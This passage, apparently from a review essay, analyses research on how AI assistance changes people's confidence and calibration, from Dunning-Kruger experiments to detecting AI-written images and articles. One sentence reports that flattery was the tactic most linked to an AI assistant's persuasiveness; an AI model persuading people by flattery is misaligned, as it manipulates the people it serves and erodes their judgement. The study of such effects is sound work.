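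To avoid this problem, Fernandes and colleagues built a statistical model instead of relying on comparisons between quarters. In the model, a person's estimate depends on skill, a general tendency to overestimate and a noise term, σ. When σ is 1, estimates rise with skill as steeply as scores do. When it is larger, they rise less steeply, and weak performers overestimate more than strong ones. The researchers counted a result as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if σ was above 1 and people also overestimated in general. Without AI, σ was 1.78 in the earlier sample and 1.53 in Study 2. With ChatGPT, it was 1.01 and 1.13, neither clearly different from 1, so the effect vanished in this sense.

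The Dunning-Kruger effect in its ordinary sense, where the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most, was still present. In Study 1, the lowest scorers overestimated their scores by 4.5 problems and the highest scorers by 1.7, and the difference was statistically significant in both studies. The press release also calls the AI literacy finding a "reversal" of the effect. A reversal would mean that better performers overestimate more, but the people with higher self-rated AI literacy did not perform better.

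### Whether more equal scores explain the result

ChatGPT also made people's scores more alike. In Study 1, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. This similarity could weaken the effect, which depends on the difference between good and bad performers, without changing how well anyone knows their limits.

The published figures for Study 2 allow a rough test. Without AI, people's estimates of their own scores were 0.29 problems higher for each extra correct answer, so overestimation fell by 0.71. With AI, estimates were 0.44 higher and overestimation fell by 0.56. The table uses these figures to compare a low scorer, one standard deviation below the average, with a high scorer, one standard deviation above it. The middle row is hypothetical. It keeps the self-assessment of people without AI and changes only the spread of scores.

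| Case | Standard deviation of scores | Rise in estimate per correct answer | How much more low scorers overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3.59 | 0.29 | 5.1 problems |
| Without AI, but with scores as equal as with AI | 2.44 | 0.29 | 3.5 problems |
| With AI | 2.44 | 0.44 | 2.7 problems |

The gap in overestimation between low and high scorers roughly halves with AI, and about 70% of that reduction comes from scores being more equal. The rest comes from estimates rising by 0.44 for each extra point scored, instead of 0.29 without AI. That difference has a margin of error of about 0.22, so it could be chance. The calculation suggests that more equal scores could account for most of the change, and possibly all of it, though it assumes a straight-line relationship and ignores the upper limit of 20 on estimates.

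The researchers' model improves on this because it tries to separate the spread of skill from the noise in self-assessment. Even so, its plausible ranges for σ in Study 2 overlap: 0.93 to 1.36 with AI and 1.18 to 1.96 without. When there are few weak performers, no model can provide much information about how they judge themselves. Fernandes and colleagues concede that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they did, rather than removing the effect.

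### Separating output from understanding

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) disputes the popular idea that AI strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect, but accepts that the effect flattens with AI and offers an explanation. Koch proposes tracking four things separately: the quality of a person's output, their understanding, their estimate of their own ability, and their calibration. Without tools, output is a fair guide to understanding, because a novice's essay usually reads like a novice's work. With a chatbot, a novice can hand in a polished essay without having learned anything. If novices then judge their ability by the essay, their opinion of themselves rises with the output while their understanding stays the same. Koch calls this "metacognitive decoupling".

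Koch summarises a field experiment with 994 students that gives the clearest support for separating output from understanding. Bastani and colleagues gave some of the students a plain GPT-4 chatbot for practice, which improved their practice results by 48%. On a later test without it, these students did 17% worse than those who had never had it. A version designed to protect learning raised practice results by 127% and largely avoided the later loss.

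Koch's paper synthesises other people's research and contains no new data. Its first figure shows illustrative values for scores and self-assessments with and without AI. The proposal also fits the logic experiments less well than Koch suggests. Those experiments measured scores and estimates but not understanding, and overestimation is the estimate minus the score, so calibration was not an independent fourth measurement. If AI harmed calibration, people with ChatGPT should have overestimated their scores more than people without it, but in Study 2 they did not.

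The idea is still useful to anyone who relies on a reviewer. Koch predicts that confidence will stay closer to ability when people have evidence from outside the AI's output, such as subject expertise or feedback, which agrees with what Jones and colleagues found about feedback. The idea also implies that a regular user's impressive work with an AI is poor evidence that the user could find a fault in that work.

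### Results that point elsewhere

Study 2 repeated the main findings of Study 1, but the same team ran both studies using the same problems. There is also evidence that working with an AI assistant does not always lead to overestimation. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and on average they underestimated. The control group, which had no AI, scored 0.93 questions higher than predicted, and the group that had only an AI assistant scored 0.53 higher. The area under the curve was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it. Neither measure differed significantly across the groups. However, predicting a score on a short test is a different task from estimating a score already achieved.

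A more direct test of familiarity would follow the same people as they become regular users. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, while the share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. On the most complex of four mathematical problems, 48% of answers were correct, but people's belief that their answers were right was about 35 points higher. Near-universal daily use had evidently not made them good judges of their own answers to hard problems. But each survey had 21 to 36 participants, some people joined or left between surveys, and there was no comparison group or significance test, so the study can't show whether AI use made their judgement better or worse.

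### From one's own score to somebody else's output

Estimating one's own score with AI help is a different judgement from reviewing AI output. People in the logic experiments chose the answers themselves, and many relied heavily on ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues classed 59% of participants in Study 1 as highly trusting, often because they copied the question into ChatGPT and accepted its answer. These participants were largely estimating ChatGPT's score when they estimated their own.

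Participants in Study 1 also overestimated ChatGPT, and did so more after using it. Before the problems, they thought it would solve 16.5 of the 20 on its own, and afterwards they thought it would have solved 17.7. It averaged 13.65. They also ranked it higher against other AI systems after using it, at the 76th percentile instead of the 70th. Their experience with it in the study was limited to 20 problems without feedback.

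Participants' confidence in each answer is closer to what a reviewer reports. In Study 1, it averaged 82% for correct answers and 77% for incorrect ones, with an area under the curve of 0.62. In Study 2, the area was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without. Confidence therefore distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones slightly better than chance, and about equally well with or without AI. But participants had to solve each problem, while a reviewer can reject an output after finding a single fault, without knowing the right answer.

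The questionnaire measured AI literacy, not how often people used AI. Kaufman and colleagues found no link between language-model use and accuracy among their programmers, which is some evidence against the idea that use alone teaches people to spot faults. Daily practice with a chatbot helps most on work where mistakes soon come to light, such as code that the user runs against cases with known answers. Someone who spent a year accepting summaries that nobody checked would be just as familiar with the tool but would have far less reason to be confident.

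## How the AI's answer changes the reviewer's certainty

The AI's answer can change how sure reviewers feel, however well they know the subject and the tool. If they see the answer first, they may not try to work one out themselves. They may take smooth writing or a high confidence score as evidence that the answer is right. Reading an explanation can also make them feel that they understand the answer when they don't.

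In most experiments on these effects, people answer questions with an AI's help rather than review its output. The two tasks overlap when reviewers check an answer against their own idea of what it should be. If the AI has already shaped that idea, they are unlikely to find anything wrong.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer, and it was wrong almost every time.

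Some participants had no AI, while others could ask for its answer to each question. In Study 1a they asked the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later studies used stored answers. In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

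| Study | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, no payment | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, no payment | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
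| 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they knew or could have reached.

Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, confidence averaged 29.6 among people without AI and 75.9 among people with it, about two and a half times as high. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5, nearly twice as high. Marcoccia and colleagues use both descriptions in different parts of the paper, and each is correct for one of the comparisons.

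Setting these ratings beside accuracy shows how much the AI affected calibration.

| Study 2 | Mean confidence | Questions correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, no payment | 30 | 28% | 2 points |
| With AI, no payment | 76 | 10% | 66 points |
| Without AI, payment | 38 | 33% | 5 points |
| With AI, payment | 74 | 17% | 57 points |

People without AI knew little about these films and gave low confidence ratings. The ratings also cover questions that people declined to answer, which lowers the average more for those without AI, but this explains little of the difference. Even if people with neither AI nor payment had rated every question they declined at zero, their confidence in the answers they did give would have averaged only 36. The differences are approximate because the scale did not define its numbers as probabilities, but a rating of 76 is too high for an accuracy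 of 10% on any reasonable reading.

Payment helped somewhat. With money at stake, people who could ask for the AI's answer did so on about 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. People with AI also got more questions right in all three studies that included payment. They said "I don't know" more often in Studies 3 and 4, though still much less often than people without AI. Their confidence in Study 2 hardly changed.

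When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering makes sense only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 2, paid participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while those without it lost about 1 cent. Still, someone who was 74% sure had good reason, by their own estimate, to answer. Payment gave people a reason to act on their doubts, but the AI's answer had removed most of them.

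### What happens when the AI is useful

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately had the AI give wrong answers, so that deferring to it could not be a sensible use of a reliable tool. This also means their results don't show how overconfident people are in ordinary use. Someone whose AI is right three times in four can reasonably be 75% sure of its answers and has little reason to say "I don't know". When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. People using one of these models might have been just as confident and much better calibrated.

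The experiments show that confidence can rise as an answer becomes less likely to be right, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory, where people see both right and wrong answers and can look things up. The researchers did not record whether participants used other sources. All the questions were about films, and the stakes were small.

On other tasks, AI seems to have improved calibration. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without access to language models. Those with access were more confident throughout, but they also scored higher at the same stated confidence. When novices said they were 100% sure, those with access scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%. Both groups were badly overconfident, but the group with AI was somewhat less so. Higher confidence therefore does not by itself show that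 AI has harmed someone's judgement.

Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, found that the type of help matters. Their participants made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support for memory and for judgement. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who had no help. People who handed over only the judgement became overconfident, while people who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident. (*Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* has the same abstract, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence.)

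The underconfidence is hard to explain if people simply take credit for whatever the AI does, because those with the most help should then have been the most overconfident. Perhaps people who do almost none of the work stop seeing the result as theirs and doubt it even when it is good. Whatever the reason, a manager can't assume that every reviewer who uses AI is overconfident.

When people in the event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues could choose whether to see the AI's plan, those who declined it became more confident in their own planning, and those who accepted it became more confident in the AI. Finishing a plan unaided can evidently raise self-confidence too. But the two groups already differed, because people who asked for advice had started with less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. In the study described earlier, which avoided this problem by assigning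 advice at random, advice raised both kinds of confidence. So a rise in self-confidence doesn't prove that someone relied on AI, even though AI advice can cause one.

### Confidence the AI states

Some AI systems give a confidence score with each answer. A reviewer can use it to decide which answers to check more carefully, if the score is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants chose an answer, saw advice that they believed came from an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers had written the advice, which was right for ten puzzles and came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. For eight puzzles the label fitted the advice, with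 high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. For seven it was reversed, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and for five it was medium. The researchers call the fitting labels calibrated, but they varied something closer to what earlier sections called resolution.

The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points (confidence interval 18 to 23) when the label was correct, but by only 2 points (0 to 4) when the label was reversed.

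Reversed confidence labels caused two kinds of mistake. People who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it for a wrong AI answer labelled as high confidence. People who started with a wrong answer were more likely to reject a right AI answer labelled as low confidence, and this effect was much larger. Fregosi and colleagues measure the second mistake with an index that equals 1 when people reject correct advice as often as they accept it. The index was 0.54 with accurate labels and 6.29 with reversed ones.

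The label was right on eight of the 15 puzzles that had a high or low label, little better than chance. People still followed the label and rated confident advice as more useful than unconfident advice (2.48 against 1.87 out of 4). Everyone saw the same advice on the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result, although the researchers tried to choose puzzles of similar difficulty.

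### Confidence that rubs off

An AI's stated confidence can also affect how sure people are of answers they give before seeing the AI's. In Li, Yang and colleagues' *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), 270 participants guessed whether other people earned more than $50,000 a year, the task Ma and colleagues had used. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer and confidence for each case before they saw the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated.

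Their average confidence in their own answers still moved closer to 80.4%, and it stayed closer in the final stage, without the AI. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised them, had an equal say or made the decision while they watched. Their accuracy did not change, and averaged 64% without the AI's help.

Moving closer to the AI's confidence made most people's calibration worse. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so the move took their confidence further from their own accuracy. For example, if someone is right 64% of the time, a rise in confidence from 72% to 78% increases their overconfidence from 8 points to 14. The AI's 80% confidence was reasonable for the AI, but these people were applying a similar level to their own, weaker judgement.

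The extra confidence did not necessarily make people follow the AI more. When the AI acted as an adviser, people whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely were more likely to reject its correct advice and less likely to follow its wrong advice. They also made fewer correct final decisions. An AI that sounds confident can apparently make people more confident in themselves and so less willing to accept its correct advice.

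After people saw the AI's advice, their confidence in their final decisions came even closer to the AI's, differing by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 7.9 for their first answers. This match is more defensible than the earlier one, because someone who adopts an answer from a source that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% sure of it. People usually ended up agreeing with the AI, including in about six in ten of the cases where they had first disagreed.

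The study had no group that did all 120 cases without seeing an AI's confidence, which weakens the evidence that the AI's confidence influences people's own. Practice alone may have made people more confident, and since most started below 80%, this would look like movement towards the AI. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's level became less confident. A general growth in confidence can't explain this, but regression to the mean could.

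A second finding supports the researchers' explanation. When participants learned after each case whether they had been right, their confidence moved less towards the AI's, and by the final stage it was no longer detectably closer to the AI's than at the start. Feedback was a better guide to their own accuracy than the AI's confidence was.

### Confidence that people imagine

Chatbots often give an answer without indicating how likely it is to be correct. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) found that in such cases people tend to assume an AI is more confident than a human. In the basic version of the task, participants practised finding a faint striped pattern in one of two noisy images. They then watched another person and a robot make the same kind of choice, and rated how confident each seemed. The same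 statistical rules generated both sets of choices, so the robot was no more accurate or decisive than the person.

Participants took some account of the difficulty, speed and accuracy of each choice, but they consistently rated the AI as more confident. This also happened when the researchers called it a computer algorithm instead of a robot, and when the task was a general knowledge quiz. The difference was smaller when the task was recognising emotions, which is more a matter of opinion. In the last of the seven experiments, changing what participants believed about the two agents' abilities changed how confident they thought the agents were. People seem to expect machines to be good at such tasks and so infer that they are confident.

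The participants were rating someone else's confidence, not their own, and a person can think an adviser is confident but wrong. However, the results of Fregosi and colleagues show that people tend to follow advice that seems confident. If people also assume an AI is confident when it hasn't stated its confidence, its answer may have some of the same effect as one labelled "high confidence".

Fluent argument adds to this. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an AI assistant were much more persuasive than a hint that gave only its answer. People also followed AI advisers 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Part of that difference may come from better arguments, since the human advisers were other participants with no special skill. But how persuasive an argument was depended little on whether its conclusion was true, and flattery was the tactic most closely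 associated with successful persuasion.

### Explanations that feel like understanding

A good explanation should make an answer easier for a reviewer to check. It can also make her think she does not need to check it, much as the incomplete code comments made programmers more confident.

Many language models now show the text they generate before answering, called a reasoning trace, or a summary of it. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues asked 559 people to solve ten problems like those in the earlier logic experiments. One group saw only the AI's answer, one saw the full trace before the answer, and one saw a summary of the trace beside the answer.

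Summaries made people trust the AI and enjoy using it more, but did not improve their scores. Full traces lowered scores when they came from an open-weight model (one anyone can download) whose traces were long. All three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done, and neither summaries nor full traces helped them judge it.

People who found the AI more pleasant overestimated their own performance more, but trust in the AI showed no such link. The researchers suggest that smooth, agreeable text makes the work feel easy, and that people take this ease as a sign of success. The experiment did not vary pleasantness separately, so people may also have enjoyed themselves more because they thought they were doing well. A reviewer who has learned to distrust AI may still overestimate their performance.

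Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the style of an explanation matters. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw an AI's prediction. Some also saw an explanation from GPT-4o, which the researchers told to write neutrally, persuasively or extremely persuasively.

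The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. They made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The more persuasive explanations also seemed to make people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The explanations did not substantially change how closely confidence followed accuracy. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, which may have limited their confidence.

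### When the readers are also AI systems

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as stand-ins for people who read AI-written explanations of a statistical model's electricity forecasts. The explanations appeared to raise the language models' confidence in wrong answers. The results suggest what to test in people, and they matter directly to anyone who uses one AI to check another.

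In the first experiment, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was. When their estimates were wrong, their confidence averaged 3.46 out of 5 if they had seen only the forecast and its input data, and 3.90 if they had also seen an explanation and supporting statistics. Most of the extra confidence probably came from the statistics. Across all judgements, not just the wrong ones, confidence was 3.33 with only the forecast and input data, 3.81 with the statistics added, and 3.92 with both the statistics and the explanation. The increase from 3.81 to 3.92 was too small to rule out chance.

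The second experiment better isolated the effect of the explanation by giving some judges one written for a different week's forecast, which should have been useless. Confidence averaged 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The rise for the wrong explanation just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), but confidence did not differ detectably between the two explanations. Having an explanation to read may have affected confidence more than its content did.

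Explanations also had a small benefit in a third experiment, where the judges predicted how the forecast would change if the data changed. With an explanation, their confidence tracked their accuracy slightly better, though their accuracy did not detectably change. They were still far too sure when they were wrong.

When the researchers corrupted the input data so that some forecasts became unreliable, the judges spotted 30% of these without an explanation and only 15% with one. With explanations, they also accepted more of the sound forecasts, 98.3% instead of 95%. Their d′, the measure of skill introduced earlier, was about 1.1 in both cases, so the explanations seem to have made them more willing to accept any forecast rather than less able to tell good ones from bad. That is still dangerous if faulty output is rare and harmful, because a reviewer who becomes a little more accepting may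 miss most of it.

### Recording a verdict first

A reviewer can protect some of her independence by writing down a verdict and a confidence before she sees the AI's answer. If the AI then agrees, she has good reason to become surer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, she is right with probability r, and the AI is right with probability a. If their errors are independent, then after the AI agrees:

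probability she is right = ra / (ra + (1 − r)(1 − a))

If a reviewer is 70% sure of her answer and the AI is right 80% of the time, agreement should raise her confidence to about 90%. If the AI disagrees, the probability that she is right falls to 37%, and she should normally switch to the AI's answer. An AI that is right half the time should not change her confidence.

The calculation fails if she reads the AI's answer first and then decides that she would have said the same. Her agreement is then largely a copy of the AI's opinion, so it adds little, and her confidence should be closer to 80% than 90%. The calculation also fails if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If neither considers customers without a postcode, their agreement is no evidence of whether the merge function handles them.

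A reviewer has to see the AI's output to judge it, but she can decide beforehand what a right answer would look like. For the merge function, she could write down what should happen to two customers who share a name and to a customer with no postcode. She can then read the code, record her verdict and how confident she is, and only afterwards look at the AI's explanation or confidence score.

None of these experiments compared people who answered before seeing the AI's answer with people who did not, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Fernandes and colleagues recommend that AI tools ask for the user's own reasoning first, but they did not test this. People who answer first can still give up right answers, as did the participants of Fregosi and colleagues and the students of Jones and colleagues. Those students were easier to persuade of something true than of something false only if they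 had been very confident in their first answer.

Confidence can also change from one item to the next, as it seems to have done in the income task, where people gave each answer before seeing the AI's. A reviewer with several items can therefore record all her verdicts before looking at any of the AI's answers or scores, and later check some against known results. This takes time, so it makes most sense when a mistake would have serious consequences.

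The record is useful even when she changes her mind, because it helps her see where her new confidence came from. If her confidence rose from 60% to 90% because she ran a test suggested by the explanation and the function passed, the rise may be justified. If she had written "I don't know" and is now 90% sure without having checked anything, her certainty comes from the AI and should be no higher than the AI's track record on such questions supports.

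## Confidence in judging whether a person or an AI made something

A code reviewer can usually check whether a function is correct by running it, but she seldom has a test for whether an AI wrote it. The code's correctness doesn't settle who wrote it, so she has to go by style and small oddities, which change as AI models change.

People also rarely find out whether they were right. A teacher who accepts a ChatGPT essay as a student's own work will probably never learn of the mistake. If a teacher instead accuses a student of using ChatGPT, the student may deny it whether or not it is true. People may therefore learn little from practice alone, as with AI errors that nobody notices.

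### Real and AI-made photographs

In the study by Tan and colleagues described earlier, people judged whether photographs of items such as damaged goods and receipts were real or AI-made. They were right 65% of the time, and more often when they were more confident. But when the researchers converted the confidence ratings to probabilities, people were about 28 percentage points too confident at a rating of 2 out of 7 and 18 points too confident at a rating of 7. Their average overconfidence of 20 points equals their calibration error, so they must have been too confident at practically every level.

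The researchers' description of this confidence as well calibrated is therefore accurate only for its resolution, which is how well confidence distinguishes correct judgements from incorrect ones. Participants who said they were completely certain were wrong nearly one time in five, about the same rate that Koriat and colleagues found for general knowledge questions decades earlier.

Accuracy depended heavily on which AI had made the image. Participants recognised 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which is no better than guessing. A manager could correct for a constant error by reading every "completely certain" as 82%, but a correction based on the Alibaba images could be badly wrong for the Google ones.

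Some clues people relied on were also misleading. They wrongly judged 51% of the real receipts to be AI-made, often pointing to creases or warped edges, which real receipts commonly have. With damaged electronics they made the opposite mistake more often, accepting 43% of the AI-made images as real. Looking for longer didn't seem to help. The fastest fifth of verdicts were right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth 61%, probably because people spent longest on images they couldn't work out.

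Tan and colleagues also gave the task to four AI models, whose calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.54. Comparing these errors with people's makes people look too well calibrated relative to the models, because six in seven of the images the models judged were AI-made, while people saw equal numbers of real and AI-made images. The models never mistook a real photograph for an AI-made one, so they would have been right more often on a balanced set. The accuracy of the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, would have risen from 64% to 79%. If its average confidence had stayed the same, it would have been overconfident by about 17 percentage points, slightly less than people were.

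### Whether experience with AI images makes confidence worse

Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, report signs that people who use image generators know their own limits less well than people who don't. In April 2025, the researchers showed 104 German-speaking adults 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors, half of them photographs and half made by five image generators. Participants decided which pictures were AI-made and rated their confidence in each verdict from 0 to 100.

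Participants were right 63.7% of the time, but their confidence was a poor indicator of when they were right (area under the curve 0.57). Their Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.259. They would have scored slightly better, 0.25, by reporting 50% confidence every time, and 0.231 by always reporting 64%.

The confidence scale accounts for some of this poor result. It started at 0, for "not confident at all", rather than at 50%. A participant who entered 0 to mean "I'm guessing" would receive a penalty averaging 0.5 on those verdicts, twice the penalty for entering 50%. Verdicts with confidence below 60 were right between 53% and 60% of the time, so many participants seem to have used the low numbers this way.

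The table compares groups with different experience. Accuracy is each group's average score divided by 50. The last column gives the Brier score each group would have earned by always stating its accuracy as its confidence.

| Group | People | Verdicts right | Brier score | Score if confidence always equalled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has used AI image tools | 62 | 65% | 0.280 | 0.228 |
| Has not used AI image tools | 42 | 62% | 0.228 | 0.236 |
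| Uses AI tools regularly | 44 | about 64% | 0.272 | 0.23 |
| Uses AI tools occasionally | 46 | about 64% | 0.262 | 0.23 |
| Never uses AI tools | 14 | 59% | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Works with visual media | 15 | 64% | 0.296 | 0.229 |
| Does not work with visual media | 89 | 64% | 0.253 | 0.232 |

In each comparison, the more experienced people had a worse Brier score, even though they were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Their confidence must therefore have matched the correctness of their verdicts less well.

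Högemann and colleagues suggest that experience makes people overconfident. This is plausible, but a Brier score doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. People who had used image tools scored 0.280, about what someone who is right 65% of the time would get by always stating 88% confidence or always stating 42%. Only the group's average confidence could show which error was more common.

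Another result suggests that overconfidence wasn't the only problem. Before the test, participants rated their own ability to recognise AI-made images. Those who gave themselves 7 out of 7 were right 68% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.376. They would have had a better score, 0.32, if they had claimed to be 100% sure of every verdict. They must therefore have been surer of their wrong verdicts than their right ones, or have given low confidence ratings even to correct verdicts.

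The researchers also suggest that less experienced people were better calibrated because they were more cautious. Caution alone can't explain the result for people who never used AI. They were right 59% of the time, so the best score they could have got by reporting the same confidence for every picture was 0.242, yet they scored 0.207. To do that well, they would have needed roughly 78% accuracy on half the pictures and 40% on the other half, and to have known which half was which. That much insight would be surprising in the least accurate group, since the sample as a whole showed so little. The group had only 14 people, so its score may well be due to luck.

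Högemann and colleagues did not report significance tests for these differences in Brier score or adjust them for age, which was related to the scores. People aged 18 to 24 scored 0.238 and those aged 55 to 64 scored 0.317. If the AI users were mostly young, age would have hidden part of the difference rather than caused it, but people who work with visual media could well have been older than the rest. The three comparisons also divide up the same 104 people, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence. At most, they give some reason to suspect that casual experience with AI makes people's confidence less accurate.

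There is better evidence that some images make almost everyone's confidence misleading. Participants recognised images from the generator FLUX.1-dev as AI-made only 29% of the time, yet their average confidence was 65, almost as high as for the other generators (67 to 71). They also tended to be more confident about these images when they were wrong (the area under the curve was 0.42), probably because people look for flaws and feel sure a picture is real when they find none. This result rests on only five images, but it fits a wider pattern in the data, in which differences between images accounted for about 24% of the variation in whether verdicts were right and differences between people accounted for less than 1%.

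### Frequent users who are good at spotting AI text

Some people are much better than others at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge magazine and newspaper articles. Each batch contained 30 articles by people and 30 that an AI had written under the same headlines. For each article, they gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and a paragraph explaining their reasons. They received no training and never learned which verdicts were wrong.

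Russell and colleagues started with five freelancers of varied backgrounds. Four either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and got almost everything right. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the fifth's, and all four did similarly well. The paper calls these five frequent users "experts". The table shows the results for the first batch, in which GPT-4o wrote the AI articles.

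| | Five experts | Four nonexperts |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles recognised | 93% | 57% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | 3% | about 52% |
| Verdicts right | 95% | about 52% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 4.39 | 4.03 |

The experts and nonexperts were almost equally confident, but the experts were right nearly every time and the nonexperts about half the time. If 1 on the confidence scale means guessing, 5 means certainty and the steps are equal, the experts were 92% sure on average and the nonexperts 88%. The experts' confidence was therefore about right, while the nonexperts were overconfident by roughly 36 percentage points. The exact figures depend on that conversion, but on any sensible reading of the scale, the nonexperts' average rating of 4.03 was too high for their 52% accuracy.

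The experts' explanations show that they had learned which words AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Nonexperts felt sure of their clues, but they mistakenly treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse is true.

The experts judged 300 articles in five batches, and their majority vote was wrong only once. But one expert, whom the researchers call Annotator 3, did much worse in the last two batches. Annotator 3 recognised between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but 17% when OpenAI's newer o1-Pro wrote them, and none when the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid the signs that experts look for. Annotator 3 had come to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both.

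As a group, the experts became less confident as the task got harder. Their average confidence was between 4.38 and 4.48 in the first three batches and fell to 4.21 with o1-Pro. In the last batch, they gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest possible confidence. This is a good sign, because nobody had told them that the articles were harder to judge. But the averages don't show whether Annotator 3's confidence fell, which an editor relying on that person would need to know.

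### How the two findings fit together

The image and text studies don't contradict each other about experience. In both, experienced people were more accurate, though with images the advantage was small and may have been chance. The image result that seems to count against experience concerned Brier scores, which Russell and colleagues did not report.

The studies also defined experience very differently. In the image study, someone who had tried an image generator a few times could say they had used one. The experts in the text study often used language models for tasks such as editing and copywriting. They probably also knew a good deal about writing, so their skill may have come as much from that knowledge as from using the models. The nonexperts included people who used language models for other purposes, which suggests that using AI in general isn't enough to make someone good at recognizing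 AI text.

Editing AI text may also provide the feedback that this task usually lacks. An editor who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows where it came from. If she removes "testament" from twenty drafts in a month, she will recognise the word as a sign of AI writing elsewhere. People who generate images also know their source, but they may pick the best one without studying its texture or shadows.

This kind of learning depends partly on the tool. One expert who had never used Anthropic's Claude recognised 80% of its articles and mistook 30% of the human ones for AI. In the GPT-4o batch, the same expert recognised 97% of the AI articles and misjudged none of the human ones. But other experts who had not used Claude did very well on its articles, so some of what people learn from one model carries over to another.

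The sample is the main reason for caution, because five experts can show that such skill exists but not how common it is among frequent users. The researchers also noticed the first expert because of a high score, and then looked for similar people. An organisation would therefore need to test its own heavy ChatGPT users on texts of known origin before assuming they could do the same. Even a person who passes such a test may be no better at judging whether a text is true, since the experts could identify AI text while rarely using factual accuracy as a clue.

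### AI text that seems more human than human text

Ordinary readers can be more confident when judging a text that fools them more often. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked 403 Japanese adults to rate how human each of eight comments on government policy seemed, and how confident they were. A person wrote one of the comments, and seven different AI systems each wrote one of the others.

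The comment by OpenAI's o1 seemed human to 59% of participants, compared with 45% for the comment by a real person and 44% for the one by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Participants were more confident in their judgements of the o1 text than of the GPT-4o text (odds ratio 1.40, interval about 1.03 to 1.95), although they were wrong about the o1 text more often.

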